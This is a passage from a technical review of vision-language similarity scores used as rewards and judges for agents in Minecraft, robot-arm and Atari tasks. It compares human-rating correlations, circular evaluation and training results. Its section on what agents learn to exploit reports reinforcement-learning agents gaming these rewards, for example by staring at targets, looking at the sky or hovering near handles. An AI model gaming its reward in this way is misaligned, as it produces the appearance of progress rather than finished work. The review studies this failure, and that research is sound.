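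Zheng and colleagues also tested these grades directly against 227 human ratings of single recordings from about 50 tasks. For task progress, AutoEval's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). The correlation between different people rating the same recording was 0.83, so AutoEval agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. For creativity, the correlation was 0.63 between AutoEval and people, and 0.69 between people. The test did not include MineCLIP.

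A judge whose scores correlate highly with human ratings of progress can still misjudge success, because people may not give full marks to every completed task. In *MineExplorer* (2026), attempts that passed every milestone checked by code received an average human rating of about 4 out of 5.

The abstract of *MCU* reports a higher figure for AutoEval, 91.5% alignment with human ratings. Zheng and colleagues obtained it by averaging the F1 scores for all six headings, including 100 for creativity and 96 for action control. Task progress, the heading closest to task success, has the lowest score, 84.0. This score also appears to be the one to compare with MineCLIP's 34.6.

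### Why the same model scores 99 and 35

Ranking attempts isn't always harder than classifying them. For finding an ocean, a single threshold on MineCLIP's scores perfectly separated 100 successes from 100 failures. Every success therefore scored higher than every failure, so MineCLIP would also choose correctly in all 10,000 possible pairs of one success and one failure.

Fan and colleagues' test does not measure whether MineCLIP can rank two failures or two successes against each other. The pairs from Zheng and colleagues can include two failures where one got further, or two successes where one was neater. Both recordings in such a pair may show the same surroundings and tools, so recognising those doesn't help a model rank the pair.

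In the sheep example, a successful attempt has an average score only slightly higher than one in which the agent just stands in front of the sheep, but far higher than one in which it never finds a sheep. MineCLIP would therefore do very well on a test made up of successes and complete failures, but a little noise in the scores could reverse its ranking of the two attempts that reached the sheep.

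Fan and colleagues' test also differed in needing a threshold, which they set from the same 200 attempts on which they reported the F1 score. The equal numbers of successes and failures in those attempts suited K-means. Someone evaluating a new agent would have to reuse an old threshold or compute a new one from an unknown mixture of successes and failures. A stricter test would set the threshold on half of the attempts and measure the F1 score on the other half. This would probably change little for finding an ocean, where the scores of successes and failures are evidently far apart, but it might matter for building a house. MineCLIP had no such advantage in the test by Zheng and colleagues, because choosing between two recordings requires no threshold.

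The tasks also differ. Two of Fan and colleagues' first four tasks involve finding something, while the *MCU* tasks include crafting, which depends on small details that even GPT-4o often gets wrong. Nobody has run one scoring rule on both sets of recordings, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the tasks, the pairs, the threshold or the rule.

The results on the first four tasks are a reasonable guide to a new task only if its failed attempts look very different from successful ones. If the agent usually reaches the right place and then fails, the results from *MCU* are more relevant.

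### When the same model gives the reward and the verdict

Because the F1 scores were high, Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP to judge their trained agents on the four creative tasks, although MineCLIP had also been those agents' only source of reward.

By this measure, the agents that learned from the attention version succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at laying carpet, 91.6% at digging a hole, 37.4% at finding a portal and 33.4% at finding an ocean. Agents that learned from CLIP's scores got 0% on the first two tasks, 26.3% on portals and 9.9% on oceans. The comparison favours MineCLIP's agents because they trained on the score later used to judge them, and CLIP's agents did not.

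However, agents that learned from the averaging version reached 89.8% on portals and 54.3% on oceans, well above the agents that learned from the judge itself, so the bias is not simply towards agents trained on the judge. Both groups' results varied a lot between training runs, especially on oceans. The two versions also share training data and most of their design, so they may share many errors.

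The human labels only partly solve this problem. They show that MineCLIP judged a particular collection of recordings correctly, but training changes what an agent does. Suppose one ordinary attempt in 200 happens to show a view that MineCLIP misclassifies as a newly laid carpet. These errors would barely affect the F1 score. But an agent rewarded for that view could learn to produce it in nine attempts out of ten, and MineCLIP would then measure its success rate as at least 90%.

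The training procedure also gives high-scoring attempts extra influence, because each agent keeps a store of its best attempts and regularly trains to imitate them. For the creative tasks, an attempt enters the store if its total reward is at least half a standard deviation above the store's average. Fan and colleagues later trained a single agent on all 12 tasks by having it imitate successful attempts from this procedure. Its success rate was 99.1% on portals and 95.1% on oceans. But the creative tasks had no other automatic test of success, so MineCLIP presumably helped to choose the examples as well as grade the result.

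The reported success rates may still be about right, since laying carpet and digging holes are simple actions. Fan and colleagues could have checked by asking people to label a sample of the trained agents' attempts, but they report no human-judged success rate for those agents.

Jiang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained agents to dig a hole, using the reward from either MineCLIP or their own model, CLIP4MC. They had no success function, so they ran each agent for 100 episodes and recorded the average MineCLIP reward per step. As they expected, the agent trained with MineCLIP scored higher. The agent trained with CLIP4MC still scored well above one that acted at random, so it had apparently learned something relevant to digging. These scores can't show which of the two trained agents dug better holes, because only one of them was trained on the reward used to score both.

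### Comparing eleven instructions

A third way to use MineCLIP doesn't require deciding whether any single attempt succeeded. Lifshitz and colleagues tested their agent, STEVE-1, by giving it 11 instructions, such as breaking leaves, collecting seeds, looking at the sky and opening the inventory. They used their minimum-distance rule to measure how close the resulting episodes came to each of the 11 goals.

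The results form an 11-by-11 matrix, with a row for each goal and a column for each instruction given to the agent. If the agent follows instructions, the smallest distance in each row should be on the diagonal, where the goal and the instruction are the same. When the goals came from video clips, only two rows broke this pattern, because digging and collecting dirt were confused with each other, as were swimming and going underwater.

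These confusions aren't surprising, because an agent that digs a hole in the ground usually collects dirt. They could come from the agent, if it does the same thing after both instructions, or from MineCLIP, if it fails to distinguish two different behaviours. The distances alone aren't enough to determine which is the case.

Such a matrix can show that an instruction changes the agent's behaviour in the right direction. Because it compares distances within a row, it doesn't matter if some goals are generally harder to match than others. But every row has a smallest distance, even if the agent never completes the task. Suppose an agent told to chop a tree walks up to one and stands there, while the other instructions lead it elsewhere. Its episodes could still come closest to the tree-chopping goal, and the diagonal would look perfect even though the agent collected no logs.

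This evaluation is also partly circular, because Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1 to take actions that lead to a given MineCLIP embedding, and the matrix measures the distance to the embedding that the agent received as its goal. A small distance confirms that the agent can reach goals of this kind, but the clip may match the embedding without showing the action the researchers intended.

To check the matrix, the researchers watched the same videos and made a second matrix of the success rate for each goal under each instruction. In eight of the 11 cases, the agent did best on the goal it was given. In the other three, it was told to break leaves but broke wood more often, told to swim but explored more often, and told to go underwater but swam more often.

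The two matrices are similar overall, but their exceptions mostly differ. Only the confusion between swimming and going underwater appears in both. The human review found no confusion between digging and dirt, which suggests that MineCLIP had trouble distinguishing two things the agent could do on request. The minimum distances did not show the agent's problem with leaves, where a tree fills the screen whether the agent breaks the leaves or the trunk.

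Lifshitz and colleagues warn that their own labels may be mistaken or subjective. Independent raters would have made the check stronger. In *PlaySuite* (2026), for example, six annotators labelled each of 60 gameplay videos without knowing which model was playing. Pairs of annotators gave ratings within one step of each other on a five-level progress scale in 93% of comparisons.

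## Evidence from simulator state and from agents trained on the score

Where a task has a success function, researchers can check the score without human labels by using facts that the simulator records but the judge never receives, such as how far the agent is from a cow and whether the cow is still alive. Some compare the score with the agent's distance from its target at every step. Others train an agent with the score as a reward and use the simulator to count successes. Both methods are good at showing whether the score helps an agent approach its target, but much weaker at showing whether the score indicates that the agent has finished.

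### Does the score rise as the agent gets closer?

An agent has to get within reach of a cow before hitting it, so a useful reward should rise as the distance shrinks. To test this for MineCLIP, Jiang and Lu (2024) ran trained agents on four hunting tasks and sampled 10,000 steps from each, as described in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, they recorded the MineCLIP reward and the true distance to the animal, taken from an internal simulator function. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the rewards with the order of the distances. A value of −1 would mean the reward always rises when the distance falls, and 0 would mean no tendency either way.

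The correlations between the reward and the distance to the animal were −0.37 for cows, −0.46 for pigs, −0.54 for chickens and −0.59 for sheep. So the reward tends to be higher when the animal is closer, but not reliably. In one milking episode that Jiang and Lu illustrate, the reward varies with no clear relation to distance as the agent walks up to a cow.

Even these modest correlations may overstate how well the reward tracks distance. Jiang and Lu set the distance to infinity when the animal was out of sight, so part of the correlation comes from detecting whether an animal is on the screen. A score that is 1 when the animal is in view and 0 otherwise carries no information about how far away a visible animal is. Yet it would have a rank correlation of −0.52 with distance if the animal were out of view in a tenth of the steps, and −0.70 if it were out of view in a fifth. Without knowing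 how often the animals were out of sight, it is hard to say whether MineCLIP's reward tracks distance at all once the animal is visible.

Jiang and colleagues instead used the animal's size on the screen, because a nearer cow looks larger. They collected 5,000 steps of an agent hunting a cow, took the cow's largest size in each run of 16 frames, and applied a logarithmic adjustment to spread out the small sizes. The Pearson correlation between adjusted size and reward was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for a model of the same design that they had trained on cleaner data, and 0.81 for their own model, CLIP4MC. A straight-line fit therefore accounts for 38% of the variation in reward for MineCLIP and 66% for CLIP4MC.

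Jiang and colleagues estimated the sizes in this test with a modified version of MineCLIP instead of taking them from the simulator. The modified version compares the word "cow" with each small square of the image and draws a box around the squares that match. If MineCLIP wrongly matches a patch of brown dirt to "cow", the estimated size and the reward may both go up, and the error then counts as agreement between them. The distances that Jiang and Lu used don't have this problem.

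Neither distance nor size is a good indicator of completion. When an agent shears a sheep, it is already standing next to the animal, and the sheep's size on the screen barely changes. The shearing click takes one step of a 200-step episode, so a score that did not respond to any shearing could have nearly the same correlation with distance as one that responded to every shearing.

### Swapping labels to lower the score of distant targets

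CLIP4MC has the same architecture as MineCLIP, but Jiang and colleagues trained it differently to try to make the score depend on how large the target looks. They treat apparent size as a proxy for the agent's progress on its task.

Their first idea was to give a clip less weight in training when the object named in its transcript was small. This didn't work, because contrastive training still separated the true pairs from the mismatched ones, even with smaller weights. They then decided to mislabel some of the true pairs on purpose. When the object is small, the training program sometimes swaps the clip with a random one from the same batch, so that the model learns to push the clip and its own transcript apart. The probability of a swap is

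P = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − a / 0.02),

where a is the share of the picture that the object fills. An object that fills 1% of the picture has a swap probability of 0.25. As the object shrinks towards nothing, the probability rises to 0.5, and above 2% there are no swaps at all. A clip with a tiny cow is therefore sometimes pulled towards the word "cow" and sometimes pushed away from it, and ends up with a lower similarity than a clip with a large one.

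Two percent of a MineCLIP frame is about 820 pixels, a square less than 30 pixels wide. The swaps can therefore teach the model to score a distant cow lower than a nearer one, but they add no information about what happens once the cow is larger than that, including whether it is milked or killed.

The method also needs an object to measure. Jiang and colleagues point out that when an agent is told to dig a hole, the hole doesn't exist until the agent digs it. They expect no benefit from the swaps on such tasks, and they capped the swap probability at 0.5 partly so that the model would keep what MineCLIP had learned about them.

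To test whether the new score helps agents learn, the researchers trained agents separately on eight tasks. Each agent received the score as a reward, plus 100 points from the simulator when it completed the task. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Official MineCLIP | MineCLIP retrained on cleaner data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
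| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The three models perform almost equally on milking and shearing, where one click finishes the job once the agent is close enough. Spiders and zombies come to the agent, but hunted animals run away after each hit and the agent has to catch up again. A score that rises as the agent gets closer makes a large difference in hunting.

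It also seems to make learning more reliable. For hunting a cow, the official MineCLIP averages 11.6% over four runs, with a standard error of 11.1. A standard error that close to the average means that nearly all the successes came from one run. CLIP4MC averages 39.8%, with a standard error of only 2.5.

The comparison with the official MineCLIP slightly favors the new models, because Jiang and colleagues trained theirs for 20 passes through the data and kept the versions that worked best as rewards, while the official MineCLIP is a single fixed model. The retrained MineCLIP had the same advantage as CLIP4MC and differs from it only in lacking the swaps, so the rise from 17.3% to 39.8% on cows is the fairer measure of the swaps' effect.

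A model that is better at matching clips with transcripts is not necessarily a better reward. When Jiang and colleagues filtered their training data by object size as well as overall similarity, the retrained MineCLIP ranked a clip's own transcript first 12.4% of the time instead of 12.7%. But halfway through training, agents rewarded by that model killed the cow in 15.6% of attempts, against 0.7% for agents rewarded by the model trained without the size filter. By the end of training, the rates were 17.3% and 12.1%, a difference well within the noise.

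### A reward that ignores the action

Jiang and Lu replaced the MineCLIP score with a "focal reward", which uses the same trained weights as MineCLIP but measures only where the target is on the screen.

GPT-4 first picks out the object the agent has to aim at, such as the cow in "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". A modified MineCLIP then produces an embedding for each small square of the image and compares it with the word "cow" and a list of other common Minecraft words. A square gets a 1 if "cow" is the most probable word and its probability is above 0.2, and a 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted average of these values, with weights ranging from almost 1 at the centre to about 0.15 in the corners. It therefore rises as the agent approaches the cow and turns to face it, which the agent has to do anyway because a Minecraft player can only hit what is under the crosshair.

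The weighting matters when several animals are present. In a test with two of each animal, agents killed a cow in 67.0% of attempts with the weighting and 14.5% without it, though the results varied a lot between runs. Jiang and Lu suggest that an unweighted reward encourages the agent to keep both cows in view and so to approach neither.

The next table combines the correlations with distance and the success rates of agents trained on each reward. All agents again received 100 points for killing the right animal. Agents that received only those points succeeded in 2.5% of attempts at best.

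| Target | Correlation with distance, MineCLIP | Correlation with distance, focal | Success, MineCLIP (%) | Success, focal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.37 | −0.70 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Sheep | −0.59 | −0.70 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
| Pig | −0.46 | −0.76 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
| Chicken | −0.54 | −0.84 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

The focal reward is far better for training but would be useless as a judge because, as Jiang and Lu acknowledge, it ignores the action in the instruction. It gives the same score for hunting a cow, milking a cow and looking at a cow, and an agent standing right in front of a live cow scores close to the maximum. Agents trained on it learn to kill because it brings them within reach of the cow, where they eventually hit it, and the simulator then rewards them for the result. A high success rate in this kind of experiment therefore shows that a reward is good at guiding an agent to its target,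 but not that it can recognise a finished task.

The focal reward also shows that MineCLIP's image encoder holds much information about where objects are. In a small check on 24 objects in Minecraft screenshots, the modified model found 22, while Grounded SAM, a general-purpose object detector, found 14. So the MineCLIP score tracks distance poorly at least partly because the standard rules compress each clip into one embedding before comparing it with the text.

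Liu and colleagues fill the same gap with simulator data. They add a distance reward to the MineCLIP score, using simulated lidar to measure how far away the target is. In combat tasks, the agent earns this reward whenever it gets closer to the target than it has been so far in the episode.

### MineCLIP against rewards written by hand

The original training results for MineCLIP look better than those of Jiang and Lu. Fan and colleagues trained agents on eight programmatic tasks, again with a simulator reward for success. They compared MineCLIP with their own hand-written rewards, which used the simulator's measurements, and with the success reward alone. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

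| Task | MineCLIP[attn] | MineCLIP[avg] | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
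| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the attention version of MineCLIP (MineCLIP[attn]) reaches 37%, the hand-written rewards 45% and the success reward alone 7%. Fan and colleagues ran a paired t-test on the eight differences between MineCLIP[attn] and the hand-written rewards, got a p-value of 0.40 and concluded that the two are comparable.

That conclusion is too strong for eight tasks with such mixed results. MineCLIP is 35 points ahead on hunting a cow but 40 behind on shearing a sheep and 34 behind on hunting one. The eight differences give a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points worse than the hand-written rewards to about 12 points better. The test found no difference, but it could easily have missed a large one. MineCLIP clearly does help a great deal compared with the success reward alone, and it needs no access to the simulator's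 measurements.

The results also vary widely between training runs. The figure for milking a cow is 64.5 ± 37.1 with MineCLIP and 62.8 ± 40.1 with the hand-written reward. With either reward, some agents evidently learned the task well while others hardly learned it.

Both versions of MineCLIP agreed almost perfectly with human labels on the creative tasks, but they differed far more as rewards for training. Agents learning to hunt a cow reached 83.5% success with the attention version and 0% with the averaging version. The tasks are not the same, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it shows that near-perfect agreement on labelled recordings doesn't guarantee that a score will train an agent successfully.

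Agents trained on the original CLIP's scores never succeeded at any of the eight tasks. Agents trained with only the success reward won 47.8% of their fights with spiders, so on that task CLIP's score was worse than no score. Fan and colleagues think CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's blocky creatures look too different from real animals.

The three studies used the same official MineCLIP but reported very different success rates. Fan and colleagues' agent successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts, compared with 11.6% for Jiang and colleagues and 3.8% for Jiang and Lu. For hunting a sheep, the rates were 8.1%, 28.5% and 5.3%, respectively. Fan and colleagues trained one agent on four animal tasks together, had it imitate its own best attempts and penalised jerky movement. The other two groups trained a separate agent for each task and used neither self-imitation nor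 the movement penalty. A training result therefore depends heavily on the learning procedure, so a single success rate is weak evidence about the score.

The two studies also weighted the score differently. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the MineCLIP reward by 0.1, which worked best in five of their six trials, while Jiang and Lu left it at full strength. Both groups discounted future rewards by 1% per step. Suppose an agent could earn nearly 1 point per step by looking at a cow from a distance. At full strength, a 200-step episode of looking would be worth about 87 points at the start, not far below the 100 points for a kill, which the agent hasn't yet learned to make. At a weight of 0.1, even 500 steps of looking would be worth only about 10 points.

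### What agents learn to exploit

Jiang and Lu observed this behaviour in agents trained on the MineCLIP reward, which tended to stare at the animal from a distance instead of approaching it. Fan and colleagues had introduced DELTA because agents rewarded with the raw probability did the same with portals. The new-maximum rule in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* also removes the incentive to stare.

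No single rule fixes the problem on every task. On the animal tasks, Fan and colleagues compared DIRECT, which subtracts the chance level from the probability, with the raw probability and with DELTA. Success at hunting a cow was 83.5% with DIRECT and zero with the other two. Success at milking was 64.5% with DIRECT, 8.6% with the raw probability and 7.6% with DELTA. The raw probability may have failed because it gives a small reward at every step whatever the agent does, and killing the cow ends the episode and stops that reward. Under DELTA, the agent loses the reward it got for finding an animal if the animal wanders out of view.

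When Jiang and colleagues used the official MineCLIP to train agents to hunt chickens, the agents kept looking at the sky and never killed a chicken. Looking up evidently earned a high score for "hunt a chicken in plains with a diamond sword". Jiang and colleagues attribute this behavior to mismatched speech and pictures in the YouTube data. Agents trained with their cleaner version of MineCLIP learned to hunt chickens some of the time.

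A set of recordings made to test the judge would probably not have revealed this error, because few people collecting failed attempts at hunting a chicken would think to include long shots of empty sky. In Jiang and Lu's recordings, which apparently come from agents trained on the focal reward, MineCLIP's correlation with distance is stronger for chickens than for two of the other three animals. But agents trained on MineCLIP's own reward had their worst result on chickens, with no successes. The recorded agents had no incentive to seek out the views that MineCLIP scores wrongly.

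It isn't always obvious that such behaviour is a failure. Jiang and Lu also trained agents on the creative task "dig a hole". The agent trained with MineCLIP dug up a single block, then stood beside the shallow hole and looked at it, while the agent trained with the focal reward stood in its hole and kept digging down. Jiang and Lu consider both behaviours reasonable readings of the prompt, and a person might well agree, but the first agent would disappoint someone who wanted a deep hole. Fan and colleagues' 91.6% success rate for digging a hole is based on MineCLIP's own judgements, so it could include many shallow holes like this one.

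Average scores of trained agents need similar caution. In *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (2024), agents trained with a new method get higher average MineCLIP scores than agents trained with the established DreamerV3. The paper interprets this as a sign that the new agents find relevant objects sooner, and an average like this can support little more than that. The paper measures task success separately.

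### The same pattern with robot arms

Experiments with simulated robot arms separate approach from completion more clearly, because an arm can hover a few centimetres from a handle without completing the task. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this on Meta-world, a collection of tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. Its score was the cosine similarity between the instruction and the current image, computed with LIV, a contrastive image-language model made for robotics.

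They first computed the score along an expert's successful attempt at pressing a button from above. It reflected some of the arm's progress but didn't rise steadily towards the end. They then examined an agent trained on the score. When told to close a window, the agent moved the gripper near the window, and when told to open a door, it moved the gripper to where it would be after the door had opened. It never touched the handle in either task. The agent had learned to reproduce part of the final image without performing the action that leads to it.

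Fu and colleagues compared several rewards on ten tasks, with five training runs each. Agents rewarded only for success completed the tasks 37% of the time on average. When the LIV score was added to the reward, this fell to 28%. In a separate comparison, agents that received only a similarity score, following the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, solved none of the tasks.

Adding the LIV score lowered the success rate from 50% to zero for opening a door and from 80% to 40% for opening a window. It improved only the "reach" task, from 60% to 80%, where the arm just has to move to a given point. The gain is probably one more successful run out of five, but it is what one would expect from a score that measures whether the arm is approaching its target. The harm may be specific to LIV, since adding the ordinary CLIP score instead left the average success rate almost unchanged, at 38%.

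Their remedy, FuRL, leaves the pretrained model as it is and adds two small networks that adjust its image and text embeddings. The networks learn from comparisons. An image from a successful attempt should score higher than one from a failed attempt, and a later image in a successful attempt should score higher than an earlier one. The loss for a pair is

max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + δ),

where r is the adjusted score and δ is the margin by which the better image should win. This only works once there are successes to learn from. Until then, FuRL ranks images by their similarity to a picture of the goal, and a second agent that learns from the success reward alone takes turns at controlling the arm, which helps when the first gets stuck. The full method succeeded 76% of the time. It is no longer zero-shot, however, because the simulator has to identify successful attempts at the very task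 that the agent is learning.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changed the scoring rule instead. It uses a video-language model trained on instructional videos of people, and gives the agent a single reward at the end of each episode. The program reduces the episode's 128 frames to 32, embeds them as one video, and uses the dot product with the embedding of the task description as the reward. The score covers the whole movement, and because earlier steps get no reward, the agent can't build up reward by holding a promising pose.

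Agents trained on this score alone learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button before they had received any reward from the simulator. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on a contrastive score can be enough for an agent to complete a task. However, each of these tasks takes little more than one push, and Sontakke and colleagues chose the best version of each agent by its true reward, which they admit would not be available in a real setting.

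On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the arm sometimes approached the object but failed to complete the task. One demonstration with the correct movements then improved the results by about 200%. When Sontakke and colleagues gave ordinary CLIP only the last image of the episode, agents learned almost nothing. They suggest that a still image shows which objects are present but not how they are moving or whether the task is complete.

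In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later tested the LIV and RoboCLIP rewards on Meta-world tasks, using videos that included failed and partly successful attempts. Both did worse than their own reward model, which they had trained to estimate progress. They argue that a model trained only on successful demonstrations may give high rewards to failures because it has never seen any. They therefore create examples of failure by playing part of a successful video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and the video then rewinds, the robot appears to drop it. In a ten-frame video that runs forward to frame six and then back three frames, the model has to learn progress values that rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

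Even with this training, Zhang and colleagues have a human supervisor, rather than the model, decide during learning whether the robot has succeeded. They considered counting an attempt as a success when its score passed a threshold, but a fixed threshold doesn't work because the range of scores differs between new tasks.

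## Controlled tests of the right scene with an unfinished action

When a trained agent stops just before finishing its task, the cause may be the score or the learning procedure. A controlled test can separate the two. The researcher keeps the place, objects and tools the same, changes only the action, its order or the text, and measures how much the score changes.

For the sheep-shearing task, such a test needs three clips: an empty beach (unrelated), an agent standing in front of the sheep with shears in hand (context-only), and an agent shearing the sheep (completed). A "low" score for the context-only clip could mean a score below that of the completed action, below the threshold for success, or no higher than that of the beach. One of these can be true without the others. If the three clips had similarities to the prompt of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30, the context-only clip would score below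 the completed action but far above the beach, and it would pass any threshold under 0.28.

### Reversed, negated and half-finished attempts

The test in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* comes closest to covering all three cases. It paired written instructions with recordings of expert play in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. In Minigrid, the agent walks through a grid of rooms and touches objects in a set order. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft.

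The tests compared matched pairs, where the recording shows what the instruction describes, with mismatched pairs and manipulated pairs. A manipulated pair is a matched pair with either the recording or the instruction altered. The table lists the alterations, with examples in the style of Montezuma's Revenge and the verdict a careful person would give.

| Change to a matched pair | Example | Does the recording satisfy the text? |
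|---|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | "climb down the ladder", but the player moves up | No |
| Negate the instruction | "do not climb down the ladder", but the player does | No |
| Join two pairs and swap the order in one half | "jump over the skull, then climb the ladder", but the player climbs first | No |
| Join two instructions but show only one recording | the same text, but the player only jumps | No |
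| Join two recordings but keep only one instruction | "jump over the skull", and the player also climbs | Yes |
| Rephrase the instruction | "go down the ladder" | Yes |

In all three games, the models gave manipulated pairs high similarities even when the recording clearly failed the instruction. The paper plots these similarities but does not tabulate them, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. The last two rows of the table need separate treatment because a high score is correct there, and including them in an average over all manipulated pairs would make the models look worse than they are.

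The paper names two failures. In "state entanglement", the score follows shared words and images instead of the change the action causes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar scores. In "composition insensitivity", the score hardly depends on whether all the steps are present and in the right order. For example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn most of the score just for picking up the tool.

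The researchers had fine-tuned these models on about 80,000 pairs each for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, so the models were not zero-shot judges. The training data included similar manipulated pairs as examples to reject. A model without that training would probably do no better, though the researchers didn't test one.

A model built for video did not help either. Of the held-out Crafter pairs that a CLIP-based judge accepted, 98% were correct, compared with 21% for a judge based on X-CLIP, a video-text model. In Minigrid the figures were 73% and 17%. The F1 scores printed beside these figures don't follow from them, so they may be approximate. The researchers suspect that X-CLIP did poorly because the graphics were cartoonish.

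### Why false positives did more harm

During training, agents ran into many errors that had not shown up in the held-out pairs. In Montezuma's Revenge, they collected reward across large parts of the rooms, including for falling off cliffs. Minigrid also produced many false negatives, in which the agent reached the goal but the model did not reward it. The researchers attribute these to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which are unlike the images used to train CLIP.

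To find out which kind of error matters more, one experiment replaced the model with rewards computed from the game's coordinates and added errors on purpose. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states (an exploration bonus) always learned to leave through the right door. Adding a perfect reward for each instruction made it learn somewhat faster. When the added reward also gave small amounts for merely coming near each target, the success rate fell to 73%. When it ignored the order of the instructions, the rate fell to 17%, because agents kept walking to the exit without first fetching the key.

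The reward for coming near most closely resembles an alignment score that is high on context-only clips. The agent did worse with this reward than with no instruction reward at all, a condition the researchers treat as the extreme case of false negatives.

Another experiment compared false negatives with false positives. One reward function omitted a given percentage of the sub-goals, and another rewarded every sub-goal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The false positives did more harm. But a map has far more places than sub-goals, so the same percentage produced many more false positives than false negatives, and the result doesn't show that a single false positive is more harmful than a single false negative.

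The theoretical argument treats the score as an estimate, h, of the reward that the agent can still collect. Suppose the only true reward is 1 at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ. A state n steps from the goal is then worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.37 at 100. An agent that gets credit for an unfinished sub-task still has to go back and finish it, so a state that seems to be 50 steps from the goal may be 100 steps away, which makes h too high.

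A bound from earlier work limits how much an agent can lose by learning from such an estimate. The part of the loss that comes from the estimate itself is at most

(1 − β) γ (A + B),

where β is between 0 and 1, and a smaller β gives the estimate more weight. A adds up how far h falls below the true value along the path of the best possible agent. B adds up how far h exceeds the best achievable value, in the version of the task that includes the estimate, along the path of the agent that is learning. Both sums give later steps less weight.

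If h is cautious enough everywhere, B can't be positive and only A matters. If h is too high in some states, the agent may seek them out, which makes B larger. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every false positive slows learning, but it does explain how false positives can compound in a way that missed rewards don't.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose very hard games with few rewards, which may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct attempts can sometimes help exploration.

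### A reward paid once, above a threshold

Their remedy, called BiMI (for "binary mutual information"), pays the agent once when the similarity passes a strict threshold and then moves on to the next instruction. The reward is

r = max(b − p, 0),

where b is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The other term, p, is the share of steps at which the previous version of the agent passed the threshold for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" seems to be fulfilled at 40% of all steps, the model is probably wrong much of the time, and the reward drops to 0.6.

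The threshold is set using only matched pairs, so that at least 90% of them should pass. This limits false negatives, but it limits false positives only if clips that show the right scene but an unfinished action score below nearly all clips of completed actions. The manipulated pairs give reason to doubt that they do.

The table shows agents' scores with and without BiMI. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame, ELLM- compares it with several recent frames, and DEIR is an exploration bonus. Each score combines the success rates on all the sub-tasks, and the scale differs between games.

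| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without BiMI, agents rewarded with either alignment score did no better than agents with no added reward, and in two of the games they did much worse. In Minigrid, adding ELLM- to DEIR nearly halved DEIR's performance. BiMI eliminated that drop, and in Montezuma's Revenge the combination clearly outperformed everything else.

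Crafter is the exception, because every agent that used an alignment score there, with or without BiMI, did worse than one with no added reward. The researchers point to their fixed list of instructions, which led towards mining a diamond and didn't allow for interruptions such as a zombie attack. Subtracting p also penalised actions that an agent has to repeat to survive, such as drinking water. The evidence that BiMI limits the harm from a poor score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the score worth using.

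### Objects, states and actions

In *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) tested models that had no task-specific training. They collected more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, the real world and Minecraft, and sorted them into small problem sets. A model scores each video against every description in the video's set and chooses the best match. The descriptions in a set often differ in only one respect, such as the object, its state, the action or the order of the steps.

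The heating sets closely resemble the sheep example. In some videos, someone puts food in a microwave, turns the microwave on, waits and takes the food out. In others, someone puts the food in but doesn't turn the microwave on. Both kinds show the same kitchen, food and appliance. In another set, people either pin two pieces of fabric together or only seem to, because the pin passes under the cloth or through only one piece.

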